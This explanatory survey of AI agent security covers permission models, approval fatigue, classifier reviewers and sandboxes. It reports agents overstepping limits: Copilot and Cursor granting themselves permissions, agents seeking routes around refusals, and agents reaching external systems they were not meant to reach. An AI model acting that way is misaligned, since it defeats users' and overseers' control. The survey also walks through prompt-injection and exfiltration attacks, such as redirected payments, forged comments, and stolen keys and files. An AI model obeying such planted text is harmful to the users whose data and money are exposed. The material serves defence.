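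Many of the conditions for an outbreak exist. *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat* reports that researchers found hidden injections in 506 posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, or 2.6% of those they sampled. This figure measures how often agents could encounter an injection, not whether any agent passed one on. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes a compromised release of the coding tool Cline that installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber calls it a hint of an agent worm but not yet one, since the installed agents didn't spread it further.

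*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to find security flaws and break into other computers. In a test network, it spread to about 20 machines on average in seven days. Defences against injection and poisoned skills wouldn't stop it, because it doesn't need to manipulate an agent.

Nobody appears to have documented a self-copying prompt or skill spreading among real users' agents. But self-poisoned skills would be hard to notice, since each has its own name and a trusted author, and the marketplace scans were designed to find what attackers upload. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against worms that send unwanted messages than against copies spreading unnoticed in a shared library.

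## Permissions: who may approve an action or a new tool

In Wu and colleagues' quarantine, a curator approves each new skill. Tool calls need a similar decision, and an agent calls tools much more often than it writes skills. A permission model is a set of rules for which calls run, which need approval and which the harness refuses.

| Permission model | Who decides | On what information | What an attacker must do |
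|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user | The text of the prompt | Get a harmful call past a busy user, or make it look right |
| Fixed allow and deny rules | Whoever wrote the rules | The tool's name and arguments | Do the harm with a call that the rules allow |
| Rules generated per task (Progent) | A model that writes the rules, then ordinary code | The user's request and sometimes tool outputs | Stay within the rules, or get the model to loosen them |
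| Scoped tokens | The user when connecting, then the server | The rights attached to the token | Do the harm within those rights |
| Task check (Task Shield) | A model | The user's request and the agent's messages and calls | Make the call look like a step in the task |
| Model-based approval (auto mode) | A second model | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Cause a call that the user seems to have authorised |

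### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

A test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain that fall, but not why five in six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. They may not have read or understood it. They also had nothing of their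 own at stake, and Anthropic was comparing people with its own product.

People did better when prompts described everyday actions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In another group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but participants still approved them 46% of the time.

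A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The study also did not include an attacker.

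*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

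### Why a careful user can still approve an attack

Even an attentive user can judge only what the approval request displays. When Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's comment, the coding agent's approval request presented the harmful command as the maintainer's advice. To discover the forgery, the user would have had to open the original discussion and check who wrote the comment.

Reading the approval prompt more carefully doesn't help, because the model wrote the explanation after the forged comment had misled it. The harness could instead display the author's name from GitHub's record, which the attacker can't forge by writing a comment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

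An accurate approval prompt can also lead to an unexpected result. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a developer who approves one exact command to save staged changes to a project. A script in the project adds every changed file before each save, so the command also saves private notes that the developer meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code, without any attacker. Wang planted the script, so the rate doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary projects.

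Wang also built a signed approval tied to a particular user, agent, session, tool and set of arguments. In the tests, it stopped another agent or session from reusing an approval. It made no significant difference to the saved notes, because the command was exactly the one the developer had approved.

### Rules that apply before the call

Fixed rules let the harness decide on many actions without asking the user. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which the harness first refuses any action that matches a deny rule, then runs any that matches an allow rule, and asks the user about the rest. Persuasive text from an attacker can't make this code grant an exception, but the attacker can still use any action the rules allow.

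Users often grant broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts the share allowing all commands at 5%, and the share allowing a general interpreter such as Python at another 43%. Anyone who can choose what Python runs can do nearly anything the user can.

Rules that mention only a tool's name are also too coarse. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) uses an AgentDojo task in which the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the user's rent payment. Text planted in the notice asks the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule must check the arguments to tell them apart.

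Progent's rules can do this because a model writes them for each task and can include limits on arguments. In the rent task, however, the agent learns the payment's number and the new amount only from tool outputs. An attacker may influence the rules if they adapt to those outputs, but the agent may be unable to finish if they don't. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), Progent's users can choose among three responses to a rule violation.

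ClawGuard tries to set the rules earlier, by deriving them from the user's request and having the user confirm them before the agent calls any outside tool. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ClawGuard* that it stopped every AgentDojo attack with five recent models, though those models already resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without it on each of three benchmarks. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) tested ClawGuard with two weaker models, and 4.5% of AgentDojo attacks got past it with GPT-4o-mini and 7.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

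#### Measuring what a defence would allow

An attack success rate counts only harmful calls that the agent made. A defence may also have been ready to allow others that the agent never attempted. Sharma and colleagues therefore present each defence with calls that a task doesn't need and calculate

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls it allows ÷ weight of all the unneeded calls.

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. Suppose a test has nine unneeded reads and one payment to a stranger, for a total weight of 36. A defence that blocks only the reads has a leakage of 75%, while one that blocks only the payment has a leakage of 25%.

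Researchers tested five defences, including Progent, CaMeL and auto mode. Two had almost equal leakage, but the one with slightly less leakage had a task completion rate 37 percentage points higher. Tighter permissions therefore don't always make an agent less useful. The scores also changed with the model that made the decisions and when the same questions were repeated, so a company should test its own configuration more than once.

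#### Tokens for MCP servers

For servers reached over the web, the MCP specification uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. The user signs in and approves a list of rights, called scopes. The agent's software receives a token with those scopes and sends it with each call. Each server must accept only tokens meant for it, so the currency converter can't use its token to open the bookkeeper's mail.

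The server enforces an access token's scopes even if an attacker fully controls the agent's model. But a scope for sending mail usually covers every recipient, and the token doesn't record the user's current task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes authorising only the operations that the task implies. In its tests, a blocked call prompts the user for approval, so this approach can reduce the number of prompts but doesn't eliminate approval fatigue.

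### A second model as the reviewer

Task Shield has a model check whether each call serves something the user asked for. If a planted invoice leads the assistant to send a bank statement, the call should fail the check because the bookkeeper asked only which invoices are due. An attacker can respond by presenting the harmful call as a necessary step, as many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study did. Task Shield also examines instructions in tool outputs, so planted text could influence the checking model as well as the agent.

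In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review, as do calls that match the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode sets aside broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command. A classifier reviews the remaining calls, and it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs to keep injections out, and removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to justify a bad call.

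In auto mode, a quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever it flags. When a call is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

The complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside tests with miss rates as high as 81%, in which 36.8% of actions were outside the classifier's scope. These differences suggest that the miss rate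 depends heavily on the test.

In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer works, because attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes the Codex reviewer as a separate agent with read-only permissions. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and nobody tuned them against either reviewer.

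Auto mode's classifier can miss an attack that relies on false information. If a forged email gives the bookkeeper's assistant a false address for the auditor, the classifier receives the bookkeeper's request and a call that seems to carry it out, but not the email, so it can't check where the address came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better resistance to injection.

Users also need to know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved a call by itself while its setting read "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft without asking. Users could turn this off only by removing the tool's access.

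### What induces a call and what authorises it

An agent can legitimately get the idea for a tool call, or a value to use in it, from a web page, but the page's content shouldn't count as permission to make the call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, published in August 2026, builds a defence called SARA on this distinction.

1. A model turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted operations, their effects, and any recipients or values that the user gave.
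2. After each tool output, a separate model checks whether that text alone would prompt a particular tool call. An address listed as contact information leaves no record. If the text asks the agent to forward a report to that address, SARA records the address as coming from an outside request.
3. Once such a request appears, SARA reviews every later call that has real effects. The call must fit the contract, depend only on objects that earlier authorised calls produced, and have support for each argument.
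4. Support can come from the user, from a safe default or from the result of an earlier authorised call. A value from an outside request doesn't gain support just because it appears again later.

The last rule matters if an agent saves the attacker's address in its contacts and later looks it up. The lookup is an ordinary successful call, but the address still came from the attacker. SARA would accept the address if the user had named it herself.

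With SARA, attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 15.8% to 33.3% without a defence. When there was no attack, SARA reduced the share of tasks completed by 6 to 12 percentage points, while CaMeL reduced it by 16 to 40. SARA also roughly doubled the input tokens in the tests that measured cost.

The researchers removed parts of SARA to learn what each contributed. Without the check on arguments, the attack success rate rose to 2.5% on AgentDojo and 2.7% on AgentDyn. Removing the record of earlier authorised calls didn't raise the attack success rate, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell by about 10 percentage points on AgentDojo and 13 on AgentDyn. That record lets the agent use a file name or order number that the user couldn't have known in advance.

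The tests used four standard attack wordings, none designed to defeat SARA. Language models still make SARA's main judgements, and one of them reads the attacker's text. SARA also trusts tool descriptions, so it doesn't address tool poisoning. It also doesn't cover attacks that only change the data a task depends on, so an attacker could still put a forged address in what looks like ordinary contact information.

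### The intersection of user, tool and task

A general rule combines these limits. A call should have only the authority that the user, the tool and the task all allow:

authority(call) = user ∩ tool ∩ task.

This applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975. The principle gives each part of a system only the rights its job needs.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant writes a tool that summarizes sales spreadsheets and emails the summary to the heads of department. A manager approves the tool for that job. Three months later, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to summarize payroll costs and save the summary in the private finance folder, and the assistant reuses the tool.

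| Right | Bookkeeper has it | Tool has it | Task needs it | Call gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sales files | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read payroll files | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Save in the finance folder | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Email heads of department | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The call gets no rights, so the harness has to request any it needs. The manager can let the tool read payroll files and save in the finance folder for this task only. The second and third rows then become "yes", but the fourth stays "no". The old code therefore can't email everyone's salaries to the heads of department in its last step, even if nobody remembers that the step is there.

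All three limits are needed. If the harness ignored the task, the email would go out, because both the bookkeeper and the tool are allowed to send it. If it ignored the tool's limits, code that the manager had reviewed only for sales reports could open everything the bookkeeper can. If it ignored the user's limits and the payroll permission became permanent, a sales assistant could ask the tool for a payroll summary that he has no right to see. Hardy's compiler also ignored the user's limits when it overwrote the billing file, which the user had no right to change.

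The rule depends on somebody correctly stating what the task needs. If a model does this, it may mistakenly list access the task doesn't need, and the rule will then allow it. The rule also doesn't control what happens to the finished summary, which contains payroll data and needs its own limits, such as FIDES's labels on who may read it.

### What a new tool may do

A tool that an agent has just written or installed should start with no permissions. The harness can let the agent read the tool's description and test it on made-up data, without access to the network, the user's files or passwords. A new tool that inherited the agent's permissions would have them without anyone deciding that it should.

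*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other routes when the harness refuses a call, which is another reason to start with no permissions. If new tools have no network access by default, somebody has to decide whether to grant it to a tool the agent writes to get around the refusal.

ClawGuard inspects each skill before its first use and again whenever the skill changes. The paper's introduction describes mandatory user confirmation after the automated check, but the detailed method describes only a model's verdict. Without user confirmation, the decision would be left to a model that the skill's author can try to mislead.

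An agent shouldn't grant permissions to a tool it wrote. If planted text led it to write the tool, the same text can lead it to approve the tool. *AC4A* (2026) includes a mode in which the agent keeps adding permissions until its call succeeds, and calls this mode "not secure at all beyond logging". The agent may propose a permission and explain why the tool needs it, but a person, or code that the planted text can't influence, should decide.

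The agent must also be unable to edit the files that store these decisions, or it can grant itself permissions, as Copilot and Cursor did in 2025. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing service where agents may edit the user's project folders freely by default but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory. This protects the agent's configuration and the shell profile, a file of commands that runs when a terminal opens and can change which program a familiar command starts.

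According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a downloaded project can't use its settings file to turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode's classifier is also meant to block changes to the agent's permission settings, but it can miss some. An operating-system rule that denies the agent write access to those settings doesn't depend on the classifier.

Permissions should also be easy to revoke. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also found no way within Anthropic's Claude Cowork app to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder. Nobody has to remember to revoke a permission that expires with its task, like the one for the payroll summary.

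### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published a simpler rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Its *Agents Rule of Two* says that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as payments and deletions. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three, so under the rule somebody would have to check its outgoing emails.

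Willison objected that two properties can be enough for harm. Meta's diagram originally labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", although the *MobileProbe* agent needed only those two properties to order an extra set of tattoos. Meta later changed the label to "lower risk".

Human approval is also a weak fallback if people must answer frequent approval requests. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and forged information can mislead even a careful reader. Approval is a more credible safeguard when it is limited to a few important actions whose details are checked independently, such as a payment to a new account number.

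The rule is also harder to apply to agents that save skills, because it counts properties within a session. If the bookkeeper's assistant has saved a skill based on a planted email, a later session that loads the skill but reads no outside messages would appear to have only two of the properties. The count is right only if the harness still treats the skill as untrusted.

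## Sandboxes: limiting what a tool can reach

A permission rule allows or blocks a command before it runs, usually based on the command's name and arguments. Once the bookkeeper's assistant is allowed to run a script, the rule has no effect on what the script does. A sandbox limits the script while it runs. The operating system, or other software outside the agent, controls which files, network addresses and programs the script can reach. An attacker's wording can't change these limits, because no model applies them.

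Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of login keys for Amazon's cloud service and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training against injected text didn't help because the request came from the user, and a reviewer comparing the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox that hid the file or blocked the address would have stopped the theft.

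### Files and network together

A file limit sets which folders a program may read and which it may change, and a network limit sets which destinations it may contact. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains why a sandbox needs both. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. Without a file limit, it could alter a file that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user opens a terminal, and so get network access.

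Both limits must also cover every program that the original program starts, or a script could get around them by starting another program. The sandbox software must follow any shortcut to its real location before checking whether a file is allowed, because a shortcut in the project folder could lead to a private file elsewhere.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The lightest kind of sandbox uses rules built into the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or make a connection, so it can refuse those that break the rules. On Apple computers, coding agents use a feature called Seatbelt. On Linux, they mostly use bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer's files and network. These sandboxes start almost instantly, but a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape.

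A container gives a program its own files, processes and network, but normally shares the computer's kernel. Anthropic runs code for the Claude chatbot in containers on its own servers, and uses gVisor, a layer of software between the program and the kernel. The files disappear when the session ends. Running the code on Anthropic's servers protects the user's computer, but the code can't work on the user's files.

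A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the kernel, so an attacker would have to break out of the imitation as well. Lightweight versions start faster because they imitate less hardware. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The machine can access only two folders on the user's computer: the one the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder.

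At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine, but any code the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic also moved out the MCP servers installed on the user's computer, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. Both changes made the product more reliable but left more software outside the virtual machine.

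Isolation can also hide attacks from security teams. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### How a proxy enforces a list of destinations

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on their traffic. When a command tries to contact a website, the proxy checks the site's name against lists of allowed and denied destinations. The allowed list starts empty, and normally the user or auto mode's classifier decides whether to allow each new name.

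The proxy then looks up the numeric address behind the name. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own computer, where other programs may accept requests without a password. Codex has a similar check, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that this check can't fully stop an attacker who changes the address behind a name afterward.

A list of permitted destinations was one of the few defences that worked in Rahman and Kim's tests, but it blocks some legitimate work. Most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy that enforces the list. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt encrypted traffic, so it relies on the site name that the program gives. Anthropic warns that code might give an allowed name and reach a different site through the same hosting service.

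### Using a key without reading it

Code often needs a login token to use a service. A credential broker lets the code use the service without having access to the token itself. Claude Code offers this as an optional feature. For a GitHub token, it works as follows.

1. The user lists the token as a secret and names GitHub as the only site that may receive it.
2. Commands in the sandbox see a placeholder instead of the token.
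3. A command sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
4. The proxy opens the encrypted request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

If hidden code sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets a useless string. But the user has to set up this masking. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read nearly every file on the computer, including files that hold login keys. If the user masks only part of a file and the software can't find the secret in it, the software leaves the real file readable by default.

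Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up a project and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork keeps the user's login outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a session token with fewer rights. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login.

A broker prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the account. While hidden code is running, it can send GitHub any request the token allows, and the proxy will add the real token to each one. The possible damage therefore still depends on the token's permissions. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes giving agents separate accounts, such as their own mailbox, and never the user's main ones.

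### One sandbox for the agent or one for each tool

Putting the whole agent in one sandbox is simpler and leaves fewer gaps than isolating tools individually. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares NemoClaw, which sandboxes the entire agent, with IronClaw, which runs individual tools in WebAssembly, a code format that can reach only what the surrounding software provides. IronClaw doesn't do this for tools on MCP servers. A sandbox protects only against effects that pass through it, so one unprotected helper program can undo that protection.

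A shared sandbox is weak because it gives every tool the access that any of them needs. If the bookkeeper's assistant has to read contracts and contact a mail server, a currency converter in the same sandbox can do both. With separate sandboxes, the converter could do neither.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes how a sandbox can limit each skill separately. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that declares the resources it needs and what it may do with each. Before every action, the sandbox works out the minimum right that the action requires and checks it against the manifest. As in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, a right is a reference that the program can't forge, so the skill can't gain more access while it runs.

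*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an ordinary operating-system sandbox can allow or refuse a request to open a file, but can't tell whether the request matches the manifest that somebody approved. The harness has to translate each manifest into a separate set of sandbox rules, or check the request against the manifest before it reaches the operating system.

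A company could also compromise by sorting tools by level of trust and giving each level its own sandbox, an option *SoK* lists. None of these arrangements confines a skill that consists only of written instructions, because it has no code to sandbox and any harm comes through the agent's other tools. Liu and colleagues found that most of the harmful features in malicious skills were in the instructions, so limits on scripts alone would miss much of the problem.

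### A file converter the agent wrote

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to turn a supplier's PDF invoice into a spreadsheet, and the assistant writes a converter. The converter needs to read one PDF, write one spreadsheet and use a programming library for reading PDFs. It doesn't need access to the network, any passwords or the rest of the company's files.

The harness therefore runs the tool in its own sandbox with a read-only copy of the invoice, a fixed version of the library, an empty output folder and a time limit. The assistant may propose these permissions but not approve them.

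Now suppose the assistant copied some hidden code from a poisoned example in a shared library.

| What the hidden code tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the invoice to the attacker | Fails, because there is no network |
| Read bank statements or login keys | Fails, because they aren't in the sandbox |
| Add itself to the computer's start-up files | Fails, because it can write only to the output folder |
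| Run forever | Stops at the time limit |
| Change the account number in the spreadsheet | Works |
| Hide a harmful formula or an instruction to an agent in the spreadsheet | Works |

The last two attacks work because the converter has to write a spreadsheet. The harness can reject formulas and unexpected columns, and compare the account number with the supplier's existing record. It should also treat the spreadsheet as untrusted when another agent reads it.

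Small increases in access make the hidden code much more useful to the attacker. If the harness shared the whole invoice folder, the code could copy other suppliers' prices into hidden cells, and the data would leave when the bookkeeper emailed the spreadsheet. If the converter could reach a public website to fetch an exchange rate, the code could put invoice data into a request to that site. The harness could avoid this by fetching the rate itself and passing it to the converter as a file.

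### Sandboxes in current coding agents

Coding agents differ widely in what they allow by default. The table covers shell commands run on the user's own computer. It draws on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June and July, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and a post by the makers of Zed, a code editor.

| Agent | Is the sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | Network |
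|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | Blocked until approved |
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI, default macOS profile | Not stated | Project folder | Open |
| Zed | Yes | Project folders, except Git's own folder | Blocked until approved |

Sandboxes often cover only part of an agent. In Claude Code, local MCP servers, hooks, and the built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox. The file and web tools follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that keeps shell commands from reading a file doesn't apply to the file-reading tool. The limits described in OpenAI's *Permissions* also exclude MCP servers and connected apps. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine so that one boundary covers these parts too.

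The agents also protect some of their own configuration. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can't change its settings, skills, hooks or list of project MCP servers, even if the user has allowed writing to the folder that holds them. Codex makes similar folders read-only. In Zed, the agent can ask for wider access but not for permission to change Git's folder, where it could plant a hook that runs outside the sandbox. At least for shell commands, these rules largely block the route by which Copilot and Cursor changed their own settings in 2025.

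When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. By default, the user must approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. Many users had written broad rules for shell commands, and those rules can therefore let the commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. An administrator can turn off these retries.

Developers introduced sandboxes partly to reduce approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that its agents stop 40% less often with a sandbox, and that most remaining requests are for internet access. The companies measured their own products and counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better. Nor do they show whether users judge the remaining prompts more carefully, which is the main hoped-for security benefit.

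### What 6,309 skills can reach

A skill normally runs with whatever access the agent's session has. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined how much of that access skills could use. They had a language model read the instructions and scripts of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp. They then ran all but three in an isolated sandbox.

There was evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could contact the network, and 13% could access login credentials. About 10% of the skills (628) had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. These skills offered a path for a leak, but the researchers didn't observe one.

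Most of the skills that could do serious damage showed no sign of malice. At the two highest levels of exposure, 1,306 skills received a harmless verdict and 315 a malicious or suspicious one. A marketplace that screens only for hostile authors would approve the 1,306, although planted text could still turn them against the user.

The tool declarations in marketplace skills are a poor basis for separate sandboxes. Authors can list the tools a skill uses, but the list only lets those tools run without a permission prompt and doesn't restrict the others. Of 6,061 skills with readable headers, 770 had such a list. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something unnecessary, and some did both. The format also has no machine-checkable way to declare access to credentials. If a harness enforced these lists as limits, many honest skills would stop working and others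 would get more access than they need.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces work out each skill's needs from its files, but they haven't tested this as a system. A sandbox would also help with the 2,871 skills that depend on outside software. In 99% of them, at least one dependency had no fixed version, so the skill could change without any action by its author. The sandbox's limits would still apply after the change.

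The exact shares deserve caution because the model inferred what skills could do, and only 84% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers rescanned 89 skills. They left out the most popular and least used skills, so the sample doesn't represent either marketplace. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers, also runs the scanner, and nobody outside has evaluated it. The finding that few authors declare any tools is more reliable, because it only required counting the lists.

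The study classed 5.4% of the skills as malicious or suspicious, well above the share confirmed as malicious in most earlier counts. The scores were automated, and people hadn't finished reviewing the flagged skills. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly published as such.

### What can still go wrong

#### An allowed website can receive stolen data

Cowork's virtual machine had to contact Anthropic's servers, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. Somebody outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved destination.

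Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own token. It also concluded that allowing a website is a "capability grant", because the code can then use every function the site offers. Its documentation gives the same warning about GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. Anthropic could fix the problem in its own service, but the bookkeeper's company would have to write a separate check for each outside site its assistant uses.

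#### Authorised services can be misused from inside

The assistant's mail server may run outside the sandbox with its own login. If planted text leads the model to email a bank statement through that server, a sandbox around shell commands won't stop it. Anthropic notes that the log of such a theft shows only a successful, authorised request. Preventing the theft requires a rule restricting who can receive email or a label on the data.

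#### Shared folders and libraries cross the boundary

A program that can write to a folder can leave something there for another program to run. OpenAI warns about scripts, start-up files and shared folders for this reason. Claude Code lets users exempt a trusted program from the sandbox, but if that program reads its commands from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then run the program with the user's full access.

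A sandbox around each skill would limit what the code copied in an EVOMAL attack could steal. But the copies would still reach the shared skill library, and a later agent might run one with wider access.

#### Settings can weaken or disable the sandbox

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one, either because a program is missing or because it is running directly on Windows. Codex on macOS instead refuses to run a command when the system can't enforce the chosen limits. Letting sandboxed code contact Docker, the software that manages containers, is another common mistake, since it can effectively give the code control of the whole computer.

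Code may run before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a hook that ran while Claude Code was loading settings, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it processes such settings.

Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and the virtual machine software had been dependable, but the proxy it had written itself failed. In 2026, agents being tested reached external systems that their developers had not meant them to reach. Companies choosing a sandbox therefore need to know exactly what it covers, and Willison (2026) has often complained that makers of sandbox products rarely document this thoroughly.
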